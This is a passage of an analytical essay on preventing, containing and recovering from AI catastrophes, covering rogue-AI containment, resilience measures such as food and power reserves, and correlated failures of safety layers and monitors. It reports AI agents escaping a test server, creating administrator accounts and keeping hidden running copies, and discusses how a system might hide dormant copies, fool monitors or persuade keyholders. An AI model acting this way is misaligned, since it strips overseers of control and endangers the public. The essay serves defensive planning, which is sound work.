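Containment only restricts a system. If people reconnect the networks while the system or the conditions that produced it are still there, they face the same threat again. Gruetzemacher therefore makes removing the threat a separate step, which has to come before people lift any restriction.

OpenAI's actions in early July show what can happen when a developer fixes a software flaw but leaves the model unchanged. On 5 July, the company took the compromised server offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. It rebuilt the server, blocked the known route in, reported the flaw to the software's maker and restarted the tests on 7 July. This was a quick and sensible way to repair the flaw, but the model was also a threat, and nobody had changed it. Within about a day, the model was back on the internet through a different flaw.

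The second clean-up had to go much further. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, rebuilt the affected cluster of computers and eventually stopped all training and use of the model. Nine days after containment began, they still found another version of the model running. Agents can also use what earlier agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material from the earlier break-in and used it to regain administrator access.

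OpenAI had the advantage of owning nearly all the machines involved, but a system that expected people to try to stop it might hide dormant copies on other people's devices and wait for the restrictions to end. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" after an incident, so that people can check them before they return to normal use. Replacing the affected hardware would give almost complete confidence that no copies remain on it, but at enormous cost. The remaining option is to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, which becomes harder to justify the longer the system shows no activity.

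Recovery can begin while a threat is contained but not eliminated, though it is slower and riskier then. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by more than speed, and would consider it inadequate if it restored the power supply but left a few people in charge of everything or made it impossible to change course later.

### If the system has already spread worldwide

In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice after early containment has failed. Vermeer assumes that the AI system poses a catastrophic threat and has spread around the world or soon will.

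One possibility is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 explosions. Ordinary buildings would weaken the pulse, perhaps enough to protect the data centres inside. Power grids might fail, which would leave people less able to fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the operation for an attack on themselves.

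Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the system's copies to coordinate, but the network has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely to succeed. Gruetzemacher replies that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the system, but accepts that copies would probably survive. Vermeer's last option is to release other AI programs, either to hunt the system down or to compete with it for computing power. These programs don't exist yet, and they might get out of control themselves. Gruetzemacher would use them later, to remove the threat, because they can't cut a system off from power or networks as quickly as containment requires.

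Vermeer concludes that none of the three is reliable and that the priority is to keep such a situation from arising. But Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which responders would use to keep a loose system from spreading worldwide. The conclusion therefore doesn't support putting everything into prevention as the three-stage scheme defines it. The paper suggests that g is close to 1 for a response that starts late, but gives no estimate for one that starts early.

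### Plans and legal powers

The published plans mostly complement each other. Somani and colleagues deal mainly with organisation. They recommend that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments agree on warning signs, track computing power and protect employees who report problems. Gruetzemacher says much more about which measure fits which incident, but little about who would order it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades losses of control by how severe and how lasting they are. It also puts more weight on limits set beforehand, such as where people deploy a system and which tools and permissions they give it. Under the sorting rule, those limits are mostly prevention, although a loose agent with few permissions is also easier to contain.

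Some governments have begun to prepare. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a crisis caused by rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). China includes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, and a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025 (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025).

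A plan for Class 1 or 2 also needs someone who has the right to carry it out. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed no special powers in July because each company was switching off its own machines. Cloud companies can usually close a customer's account too, but if they refuse, or the copies are in several countries, responders depend on governments.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A market restriction could lower g if criminals were using a model that its developer hosts, because withdrawing the model would end the attack. It wouldn't stop copies that people had already downloaded,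 or a system running by itself on rented servers. The law might not even cover a case like Hugging Face. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption excludes such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

American law so far does more to require reporting of incidents than to enable intervention. California's Senate Bill 53, which Stix and colleagues list among the laws that address loss of control, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A system whose copies doubled every day would multiply more than 30,000-fold in 15 days. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill from July, would add a power to order a shutdown, but an order to the developer may not stop a copy on somebody else's server.

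### Patching, outbreaks and tracing

When people misuse AI, responders often have to act on something other than the AI to stop the harm. In a cyberattack, they repair the software flaws that the attackers use. The Singapore Consensus by Bengio and colleagues reports that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent, and it makes faster patching a research priority. Finding more flaws helps defenders only if repairs keep up. Suppose a team can repair ten flaws a week and used to hear of eight. If reports rise elevenfold to 88, the backlog grows by 78 a week, and anyone with a similar model can find and exploit the flaws that remain.

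The July incident produced some of these repairs. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, links to a new version of the software that OpenAI's agents had exploited to break out. Its release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Every other organisation that uses the software still has to install the new version, and many organisations are slow to update.

Tracing an attack to its source can also save time. Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion by 13 July but didn't know whose agents were responsible, so it couldn't tell OpenAI to switch them off. Bengio and colleagues recommend ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. If OpenAI's agents had carried identification, a phone call on 13 July might have spared the company six more days of attacks on its own network. But criminals will avoid labelling their agents, so watching for groups of agents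 that act together, which the consensus also recommends, is more useful against deliberate attacks.

The same formula applies to early detection of a pandemic. Suppose cases double every four days and health workers can trace the contacts of up to 1,000 patients. If doctors first notice the disease at 200 cases, the tracers have about nine days before cases exceed that limit. If routine testing of hospital patients or sewage reveals it at 25 cases, they have about 21 days.

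Contact tracing has to be quick as well as early. Suppose each patient with a disease infects three others, half of them before the patient feels ill. If every patient stays at home from the first symptom, each still infects 1.5 people, and the outbreak keeps growing. If tracers also reach enough contacts to prevent half of those infections, the number falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out. Health services contained SARS in 2003 but not COVID-19 partly because people with SARS were infectious mainly after they fell ill, while many people with COVID-19 passed it on before they had symptoms. The value of g on this path therefore depends heavily on the disease, and AI developers can do little to change it once the first people are infected.

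## Measures that keep a disaster from becoming irreversible

Resilience starts to matter when response has failed and the catastrophe is global. It has to protect different things against each of the three irreversible outcomes, so a measure that works against one may do nothing about another.

To avoid extinction, some people have to stay alive, preferably together in a group that can have children. To avoid permanent collapse, survivors need enough knowledge, tools and organisation to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats rebuilding as sufficient if it gives them the capacity for a viable future, even if it doesn't restore today's institutions or technology. To avoid a permanent loss of influence, people have to be able to challenge important decisions and change who or what makes them, though they needn't supervise everything an AI system does.

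| Outcome to avoid | What has to survive | Measures that help most |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | A group of people able to have children | Food that needs no normal farming or trade, protective equipment, isolated communities and shelters |
| Permanent collapse | Skills, records, tools and enough order to use them | Backup power and communications, spare parts, continuity of government |
| Permanent loss of influence | The power and the skill to take decisions back | Human-held keys, manual switches, staff who can work without AI, institutions that can reverse a decision |

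The chance e covers all three outcomes, so avoiding one of them lowers e only if another doesn't follow. Suppose that of 100 global catastrophes, two end in extinction, six in permanent collapse and 12 with people alive but permanently without influence. Then e is 0.2. A shelter that saves people in one of the two extinction cases lowers e to 0.19 if they can rebuild and govern themselves. If an AI system still runs the world outside, that case changes from extinction to permanent loss of influence, and e stays at 0.2.

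### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts resilience measures by four functions. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps essential services going during the shock, recovery restores them afterwards, and adaptation changes society so the next shock does less damage. These functions don't match the three stages because the shocks can be any size.

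| Function | Examples | Stage in the three-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | DNA synthesis screening, logins that need more than a password | Prevention, or response if a system that is already loose runs into them |
| Absorb | Contact tracing, cutting infected computers off from a network | Response, or resilience if the service survives a worldwide failure |
| Recover | Medical stockpiles, offline backups | Response while the harm is limited, resilience once it is global |
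| Adapt | New safety standards, insurance, legal liability | Mostly prevention of the next catastrophe |

Resistance belongs to the earlier stages because it takes effect before the shock. A stronger login may stop an attack, but it doesn't help once power grids worldwide are down. Where the other functions belong depends largely on the scale of the disaster. Restoring one hospital's records from an offline backup is response, but it becomes resilience if hospitals everywhere have lost theirs. Someone sorting the measures listed under "absorb" or "recover" can ask whether each would still work if the same thing had happened everywhere at once. Aid from abroad and replacement parts from a distant supplier would fail this test.

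*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts "identify" first on the same list and names preparing for unknown incidents as the main challenge. This is less of a problem for resilience than for the earlier layers, since people need the same food whatever caused the harvest to fail. But Bengio and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested, and they drew the examples in their table of measures from disasters that did not involve AI.

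### When farming fails and when industry fails

The most detailed numbers concern food. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, asked whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once and nobody could grow plants outdoors again. In this scenario, foreign trade has stopped, but people, factories and power stations are unharmed.

American food stocks are lowest in September, just before farmers harvest most of the corn and soy. Even then, they would last 21 to 22 months if people ate an average of 2,100 kilocalories a day, wasted much less, and stopped turning edible crops into animal feed and fuel. In December, the stocks would last almost 70 months.

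Industry would have to make food without farms before food stocks ran out. Growing crops under artificial light would take about seven times the electricity the country generates. Richards found a better option: bacteria that live on natural gas, which companies already produce as animal feed. Feeding everyone this way would take about 16 per cent of the country's annual gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. It would also require more than 700 large plants, costing about $530 billion, or 1.9 per cent of GDP.

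Richards concludes that the country could probably build the plants in time even after a September disaster, but with little room for error. The bacteria don't provide complete nutrition, so people would need other foods or supplements. Most other countries store much less food per person. Whether construction starts quickly enough might depend on having engineering plans ready, and drawing them up beforehand would cost very little compared with the plants.

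This result applies to only a few AI catastrophes. For example, an attacker might use AI to design a disease that kills crops, which would leave industry intact. But if a misaligned system knocked out the power, or governments cut the power to stop the system, factories would shut down while crops survived.

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled crop yields after a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. They fitted a statistical model to maps of wheat, corn, rice and soybean yields and of the fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery used to grow them, then used it to predict yields without normal industrial supplies. In the first year, while farmers ration the remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, predicted yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks are gone, predicted yields are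 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Some regions could lose up to 75 per cent, with major losses in Europe and the Americas and smaller ones in most African countries.

The true losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out the effect of improved crop varieties, for which there was too little data. It also predicts only how much grows, and grain can't reach cities without fuel to transport it.

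Still, more than half the harvest would remain, and people could eat much of the corn and soy that now goes to animals. Famine after a loss of industry could kill an enormous number of people but is unlikely to kill everyone. Whether the survivors could rebuild is much less certain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of a permanent collapse an open question. If it is high, they think strengthening resilience may be particularly important.

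Bacteria grown in steel tanks can't supply much food without industry, so Moersdorf and colleagues expect people to rely mainly on adapting older farming methods. The food would have to be grown near the people who eat it. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* compares how much food people could grow within Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of globally median size, with how much they need. It assigns the shortfall to nearby farmland and estimates how much farm diesel this would save. Other small cities could do the same calculation before a disaster.

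### Power, workers and governments

Electricity could take years to restore. Large transformers are often custom-made and currently take 12 to 24 months to produce, in factories that also need electricity. Storing spare transformers would shorten the wait. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest backup power for hospitals and drills in restarting the grid. These measures count as response after an attack on one city, but as resilience if grids are down around the world.

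A severe pandemic could bring down the power grid if workers are too frightened to come in. Protective equipment for the people who run power stations, waterworks and food distribution could therefore keep a pandemic from leading to collapse.

Restoring one service may achieve little if others it depends on are still down. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Restarting a power grid similarly depends on communication between engineers, who need radios that work without the grid or the internet.

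Someone also has to decide who gets power and food first. Gruetzemacher is sceptical of existing plans for keeping governments running, because officials have to plan for a civilisation-scale disaster under ordinary political constraints.

*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 publications on what helps places withstand global catastrophes, and effective government was one recurring factor. During COVID-19, for example, more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. But governments kept working throughout that pandemic, so it is only weak evidence about a disaster in which many governments fail.

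### Islands and shelters

No place on Earth withstands every kind of global catastrophe, according to a review by Jehn and colleagues. Australia does well against the widest range, but it would still need trade and cooperation. Isolation helps an island keep a disease out but is a disadvantage if the island can't make its own fuel or spare parts. The review doesn't cover an AI takeover, and it includes factors mentioned in only one publication. It is more useful as a list of things to check than as a ranking of countries.

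Purpose-built shelters are more controversial, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite two researchers who disagree about them. Jebari proposes underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and permanently staffed, so some people would already be inside when disaster strikes. Beckstead argues that extra shelters would add little because there are already isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters.

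The value of a new shelter depends on how often its occupants would survive a catastrophe that killed all the groups that are already isolated, such as submarine crews and remote islanders. Suppose that four in 100 global pandemics would kill all of those groups. If the people in the shelter survived two of those four, extinction would be half as likely, the same reduction as halving the number of pandemics. The shelter adds very little if a disease that reaches submarines and remote islands almost always gets into it too. Beckstead's argument that new shelters add little is therefore strongest for diseases that people carry before they feel ill. Jebari's requirement that a refuge be self-sufficient partly answers this argument, because a disease has fewer ways into a refuge that takes no deliveries.

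A refuge could hold families, seeds, tools and manuals for starting a new society, whereas a submarine crew has food for months but no means of doing so. The refuge's main contribution might therefore be to prevent a permanent collapse.

### Turning "impossible" into "extremely costly"

Food and shelters don't give people back control over an AI system. For that problem, Gruetzemacher proposes listing every way that regaining control could become impossible, rather than just extremely difficult, and then preventing them, starting with the easiest to prevent.

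People can't count on outthinking a system far more intelligent than they are, so Gruetzemacher relies on physical and mathematical limits that intelligence doesn't remove. One proposal would require robots to get regular cryptographic permission to keep running. A chip in each robot would check for a recent message carrying a digital signature, which only people holding a secret key could produce. The system couldn't forge the signature or rewrite the check, which would be built into the hardware. If people stopped sending permissions, the robots would stop when the last ones expired.

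Large power stations would have a manual shutdown switch that nobody could disable by hacking alone. Restarting a station would take two people, each with physical credentials. These measures lower e because, if a system controlled the power stations after a global catastrophe, people could still stop the machines it depended on.

A sufficiently capable system might still get around these measures. Gruetzemacher's examples assume that security that works today would also hold against a superintelligence, but one that was far better than people at mathematics might find a flaw in the encryption. It might also persuade the people who hold the keys to cooperate. Gruetzemacher accepts this possibility. Closing the technical routes is meant to force the system to try less certain ones, such as persuasion, where it may fail or reveal itself. The system could also build robots without the chip,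 most easily in a country that didn't require it.

The keys could also do harm, because if a disaster cut off the office that issues permissions, automated tractors and ambulances would stop as well. Longer-lasting permissions would reduce that danger but give people less control over a hostile machine.

Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier to achieve than slowing AI development or solving alignment. That seems right for manual switches in power stations but less plausible for a complete list of ways to lose control, which would take many experts and constant updating. Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage such a project.

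### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher's other form of resilience is the ability to survive containment itself, so that leaders dare to order a drastic shutdown. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If a shutdown would certainly stop the threat, a leader who counts only lives should order it when

q · T > H

where q is the chance that the threat is real, T is the number of people it would kill, and H is the number the shutdown would kill. The leader therefore needs q to be greater than H / T. Suppose that the AI system would kill four billion people and the shutdown two billion. The leader then has to be more than 50 per cent sure. If reserves of food and medicine reduce the deaths from the shutdown to 400 million, anything above 10 per cent is enough. Many people would also count extinction as far worse than the deaths alone, which would lower the threshold further.

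Reserves can therefore make up for some uncertainty when there is no time to verify the threat. But if leaders acted every time the chance was just over 10 per cent, they would be wrong almost nine times out of ten, and each mistake would kill 400 million people. Few leaders would or should accept that, so reserves don't remove the need for smaller containment measures that people can order earlier.

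Gruetzemacher thinks food is probably the easiest place to start because research on feeding people after a catastrophe already exists. But no state has acted on it. Richards's calculation of 22 months for the United States also depends on working mills, cold stores and lorries. In a power shutdown, the reserves would have to be near the people who need them and keep without refrigeration.

### Taking decisions back

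People can keep the legal right to make a decision and still be unable to use it. Suppose AI systems take over a country's payments during a catastrophe because nobody else can restore them quickly. The government may still be allowed to switch the AI systems off, but if no human staff can run the payments, switching them off would immediately stop wages and pensions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping human expertise, independent infrastructure, workable alternatives and the right to contest decisions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical positions, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. Some institutions can already undo important decisions. For example, Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

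Organisations can test whether their staff still have the skills to work without AI. A power company could run part of its grid without AI for a day, under supervision, and see what goes wrong. If its staff can't do it, the map should list manual operation only as "planned". Even a successful test would show little about a worldwide disaster, because the test relies on suppliers and communications that might not survive one.

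It is also hard to estimate how much such measures lower e, because nobody has a calibrated scale for human influence over the future and people would disagree about which decisions matter most. These institutions and skills have to exist before the catastrophe, and they matter even more if people lose their influence gradually, without a catastrophe.

### An adversary that looks for survivors

Much of this preparation could be useless against an intelligent adversary. A system that had beaten every earlier defence could read the survival plans, find the shelters in construction records and wait for the food to run out. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that two catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone. A hostile system could cause the second once people had used up their reserves.

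If a system is trying to kill everyone and controls its own factories, power supply and robots, the objection is largely right. Food and shelters would only delay extinction, and e would be close to 1. The best hope would be measures that work even when the system knows about them. A secret shelter is of little use once the system has found it. Human-held keys and manual switches are more likely to keep working, but people have to install them before the system has its own factories.

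A weaker system would have more trouble because, to operate worldwide, it needs the same data centres, networks and electricity that responders try to cut off during containment. If it destroys the power grid to harm people, it also cuts off its own electricity, and it may not be able to replace worn-out parts. A community that can grow food without industry might outlast the system.

Whether anyone survives also depends on the system's aims. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that an AI system can cause a catastrophe without being hostile to people. A system that acts only against those who get in its way may have no reason to search for a remote fishing village. In that case, resilience would have prevented extinction, but the surviving villagers would have no say in the world's future.

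In a case of misuse, the attackers are intelligent, but they usually use a weapon that can't seek out survivors. Terrorists might choose a virus that spreads before symptoms appear and release it in several cities, but the virus can't then look for a submarine or work out how to enter a closed harbour. The attackers would have to survive and try again. Accidents that leave no hostile system behind involve no search for survivors at all, so food, spare parts and working governments help about as much as they would after any other disaster of that size.

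The strength of the objection therefore depends on how many global catastrophes would involve a capable system hunting for survivors. Suppose 25 in 100 would, and that 90 per cent of those 25 and 10 per cent of the other 75 become irreversible. That makes 22.5 plus 7.5, or 30, irreversible outcomes, so e is 0.3. If food, backup power and shelters halve the 7.5 but don't reduce the 22.5, e falls only to about 0.26. If just one catastrophe in 100 involves such a system, e starts at about 0.11, and the same measures cut it nearly in half.

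## Testing whether the layers would fail together

Suppose that prevention, response and resilience each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the layers may have a shared cause of failure, which is one condition that weakens or defeats several measures at once. Suppose this condition is present 2 per cent of the time and defeats all three layers, while failures are independent the rest of the time. If each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, the chance of losing all three is about 2.05 per cent, or about 20 times as high. Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this increase, because each layer's overall failure rate is unchanged.

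In 10,000 possible futures, the shared cause is present in 200, and all three layers fail in each of those. Every layer fails in 1,000 futures altogether, which leaves 800 failures among the other 9,800, a rate of about 8.2 per cent. Nothing links the layers in those futures, so all three fail in 9,800 × 0.082³ of them, or about five. The total is 205 in 10,000. For n layers that each fail at an overall rate r, and a shared cause with probability γ, the calculation is

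P(all fail) = γ + (1 − γ) · ((r − γ) / (1 − γ))ⁿ

Adding layers that the same cause defeats shrinks only the part after the plus sign. A fourth such layer lowers the total from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent, and a hundred more could not bring it below 2. A fourth layer that the cause doesn't affect lowers the total to about 0.2 per cent, even if that layer also fails one time in ten. It therefore makes sense to ask what would defeat a proposed layer before asking how reliable it is.

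Eslamimehr (2026) proves the general bounds in *SAGE*, a proposed system of controls on the misuse of generative AI. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the chance that every layer fails could be as high as the failure rate of the most reliable layer, here 10 per cent. If a shared cause can defeat every layer, no number of layers can guarantee a risk below the probability of that cause. If that probability is 2 per cent, getting the risk below 1 per cent requires making the cause rarer or adding a layer it can't defeat.

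Eslamimehr uses each layer's failure rate when the shared cause is absent. If that rate is 10 per cent, the total is 2.1 per cent, which is nearly the same. But a test on an ordinary day measures this rate, and each layer's overall failure rate is somewhat higher, at 11.8 per cent.

Reliability engineers summarise this kind of dependence with ratios such as the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes, which here is 200 out of 1,000, or 0.2. The correlation between the failures of any two layers in this example is only 0.18, yet the risk of losing all three rises twentyfold.

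### Why c · g · e can still mislead

The formula p = c · g · e still holds when the failures share a cause, but only if g and e are the conditional rates. In the example, these are much higher than the overall rate of 0.1.

| Layer | Overall failure rate | Failure rate after the earlier layers have failed | Chance that the shared cause is present once this layer has failed too |
|---|---|---|---|
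| Prevention | 0.1 | c = 0.1 | 20 per cent |
| Response | 0.1 | g = 0.265 | 75 per cent |
| Resilience | 0.1 | e = 0.774 | 97 per cent |

Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.001, and multiplying c, g and e gives the correct 0.0205. They differ because each failure makes it more likely that the shared cause is present, as the last column shows, so the cause is probably present by the time resilience matters. A power company might manage to run its grid by hand in nine out of ten ordinary tests and still fail to do so in three out of four real catastrophes.

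When prevention fails, responders should find out early whether the cause of the failure has also affected their own tools.

Ordinary drills can easily miss such a cause. If a team tests its response on 30 randomly chosen days, it has a 55 per cent chance of never encountering a cause that is present 2 per cent of the time. Organisers can instead build the cause into the exercise. They might tell the team that the AI monitor has reported nothing for a week because the system it monitors has learned to fool it, and then see what the team does.

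Such an exercise gives some idea of g under that cause, but nobody can run enough exercises to confirm that very reliable layers are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when the required failure rate is extremely low, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the other arguments for independence too weak. The same problem applies to a map of catastrophes, so it has to be based partly on reasoning about what could defeat each measure.

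### Filling in a grid

A grid makes this reasoning easier to check. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the measures as rows, grouped by stage.
2. List the conditions that could defeat them as columns.
3. In each cell, note whether the condition would defeat the measure, weaken it or leave it alone, and on what evidence.
4. Look for full columns, first within each stage and then across all three.

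If a column is full within one stage, that condition could disable the whole layer. If the column is full across every stage, the condition is a candidate for γ, and the map-maker should estimate how likely that condition is. In a nearly full column, the few empty cells show which measures people would have to rely on.

The map-maker can find the columns by asking what must be true for each measure to work. A shutdown order, for instance, works only if somebody notices the problem, the person in charge is willing to give the order, the order arrives and the system can't ignore it. The opposite of each requirement is a possible column. The same requirement often appears under several measures.

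Columns can be too broad or too narrow. "People make mistakes" would fill every cell without pointing to a remedy, and a flaw in one version of one program would rarely fill more than one. A useful condition is one that somebody could observe, prevent or simulate in a drill. It also helps if people who don't run a measure fill in its row, since those who run it have reason to be optimistic about it.

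### Seven alignment methods on one grid

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) fills in a grid of this kind for seven alignment methods and seven conditions that might defeat them. It shows why shared failures matter with an extreme example of ten methods that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten would fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

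Three of their methods resemble what companies already do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model rates the answers according to written principles. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.

The other four are further from current practice or work differently:

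- In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and changes them.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, a new system learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.

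The table below shows how many of the seven methods may fail under each condition. Dung and Mai's own table differs from their explanation of it in three places.

| Condition | Count in their table | Count after checking their text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the cost of safety | 2 | 2 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 5, adding Scientist AI |
| Systems learn early in training to fake good behaviour | 4 | 5, adding iterated amplification |
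| AI systems collude | 3 | 4, adding iterated amplification |
| Narrow harmful training leads to misbehaviour in general | 4 | 4 |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | 4 | 4 |
| Systems generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways | 6 | 6 |

The table lists iterated amplification as safe from both deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the text that it may be prone to both, because the systems that work on the subtasks can still become superhuman. Their discussion is consistent with the text, since they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions to the danger of early deception. The table also lists Scientist AI as unclear on jumps in ability, but in the text they describe such jumps as a failure mode, since a very capable system might develop goals by itself or do harm without having goals.

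These corrections affect the advice, because Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification partly for having the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table but four according to the text, more than representation engineering's two. Scientist AI has two, plus an open question about collusion, so the corrections weaken the case for it less.

No failure condition applies to every method, but dangerous generalisation applies to all except Scientist AI. The three methods closest to current practice share five of the seven conditions. Under any of those five, a developer who uses all three methods may be no better protected than one who uses a single method. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, so they complement each other much better. But when Dung and Mai wrote, nobody had yet built debate into a leading general-purpose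 model, so it remains unclear whether the two can work together.

The marks are also judgements rather than measurements. Each means only that there is a non-negligible chance of failure under that condition, so a column with six marks doesn't give a value for γ. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory.

Dung and Mai's seven methods all concern training or design, which is the main limit on applying their analysis to a three-stage map. All seven belong to prevention and fit in one row, alignment training, of the 22 measures sorted earlier. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance. Even if the seven methods shared no failure modes, a system that got past all of them might also get past the response.

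### How often separately made systems fail together

Engineers had good reason to hope that teams working separately would make different mistakes. If several teams write the same program without contact and a computer takes a majority vote on their outputs, one team's mistake should do no harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that hope with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

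Every program first had to pass 200 test cases. In a further million tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 of those tests, two or more programs failed. The test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The students hadn't copied each other. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. Two safety teams may therefore be less independent than they appear on an organisation chart, even if they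 have different offices and managers and work in different countries.

Knight and Leveson limited their claim to this one small application, and concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. The two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing the critics of making inaccurate statements about their work.

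Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI agents had written to the same specification. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages, yet many of their shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

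Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three with a majority vote failed 131 times. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Correlated layers are still worth having, but an estimate of p that treats them as independent will be too low.

The same pattern appears when language models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

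Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This complicates monitoring, because a developer who wants a good monitor will tend to choose an accurate model, which may have the same blind spots as the system it watches.

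Both groups looked at what happens when one model judges another. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is judging marks the wrong answer as correct. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model to be right 67 per cent of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Judges also favoured similar models from other companies, so changing the supplier isn't always enough to remove the bias.

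Asking a second and third AI model can add little when the models tend to make the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at between 0.1 and 0.3. By the standard formula for averaging correlated estimates, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduce random error about as much as 1.2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 2.1. The models Spiro tested are now old, but officials who ask three chatbots whether an alarm is real should still not treat matching answers as three independent confirmations.

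In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that estimates made by measuring each layer of safeguards around a language model separately understated how much got past all the layers together.

Anyone with test records can make a simple version of this comparison. If two monitors see the same T cases, one misses A of them and the other misses B, then the expected number of shared misses under independence is A × B / T. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses this as its baseline. For example, monitors that miss 50 and 40 of 1,000 harmful actions should share two misses if their failures are independent. If they share 20, the pair lets through 2 per cent of harmful actions instead of 0.2 per cent. Some of that overlap may come from actions that are harder to spot, but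 those actions still get through.

These experiments all compare programs or models that do the same job. A monitor and a food stockpile have much less in common than two monitors do, so their ordinary failures should be far less correlated. The danger of layers failing together across stages comes from a few conditions that affect many layers at once.

### Five causes that reach across the stages

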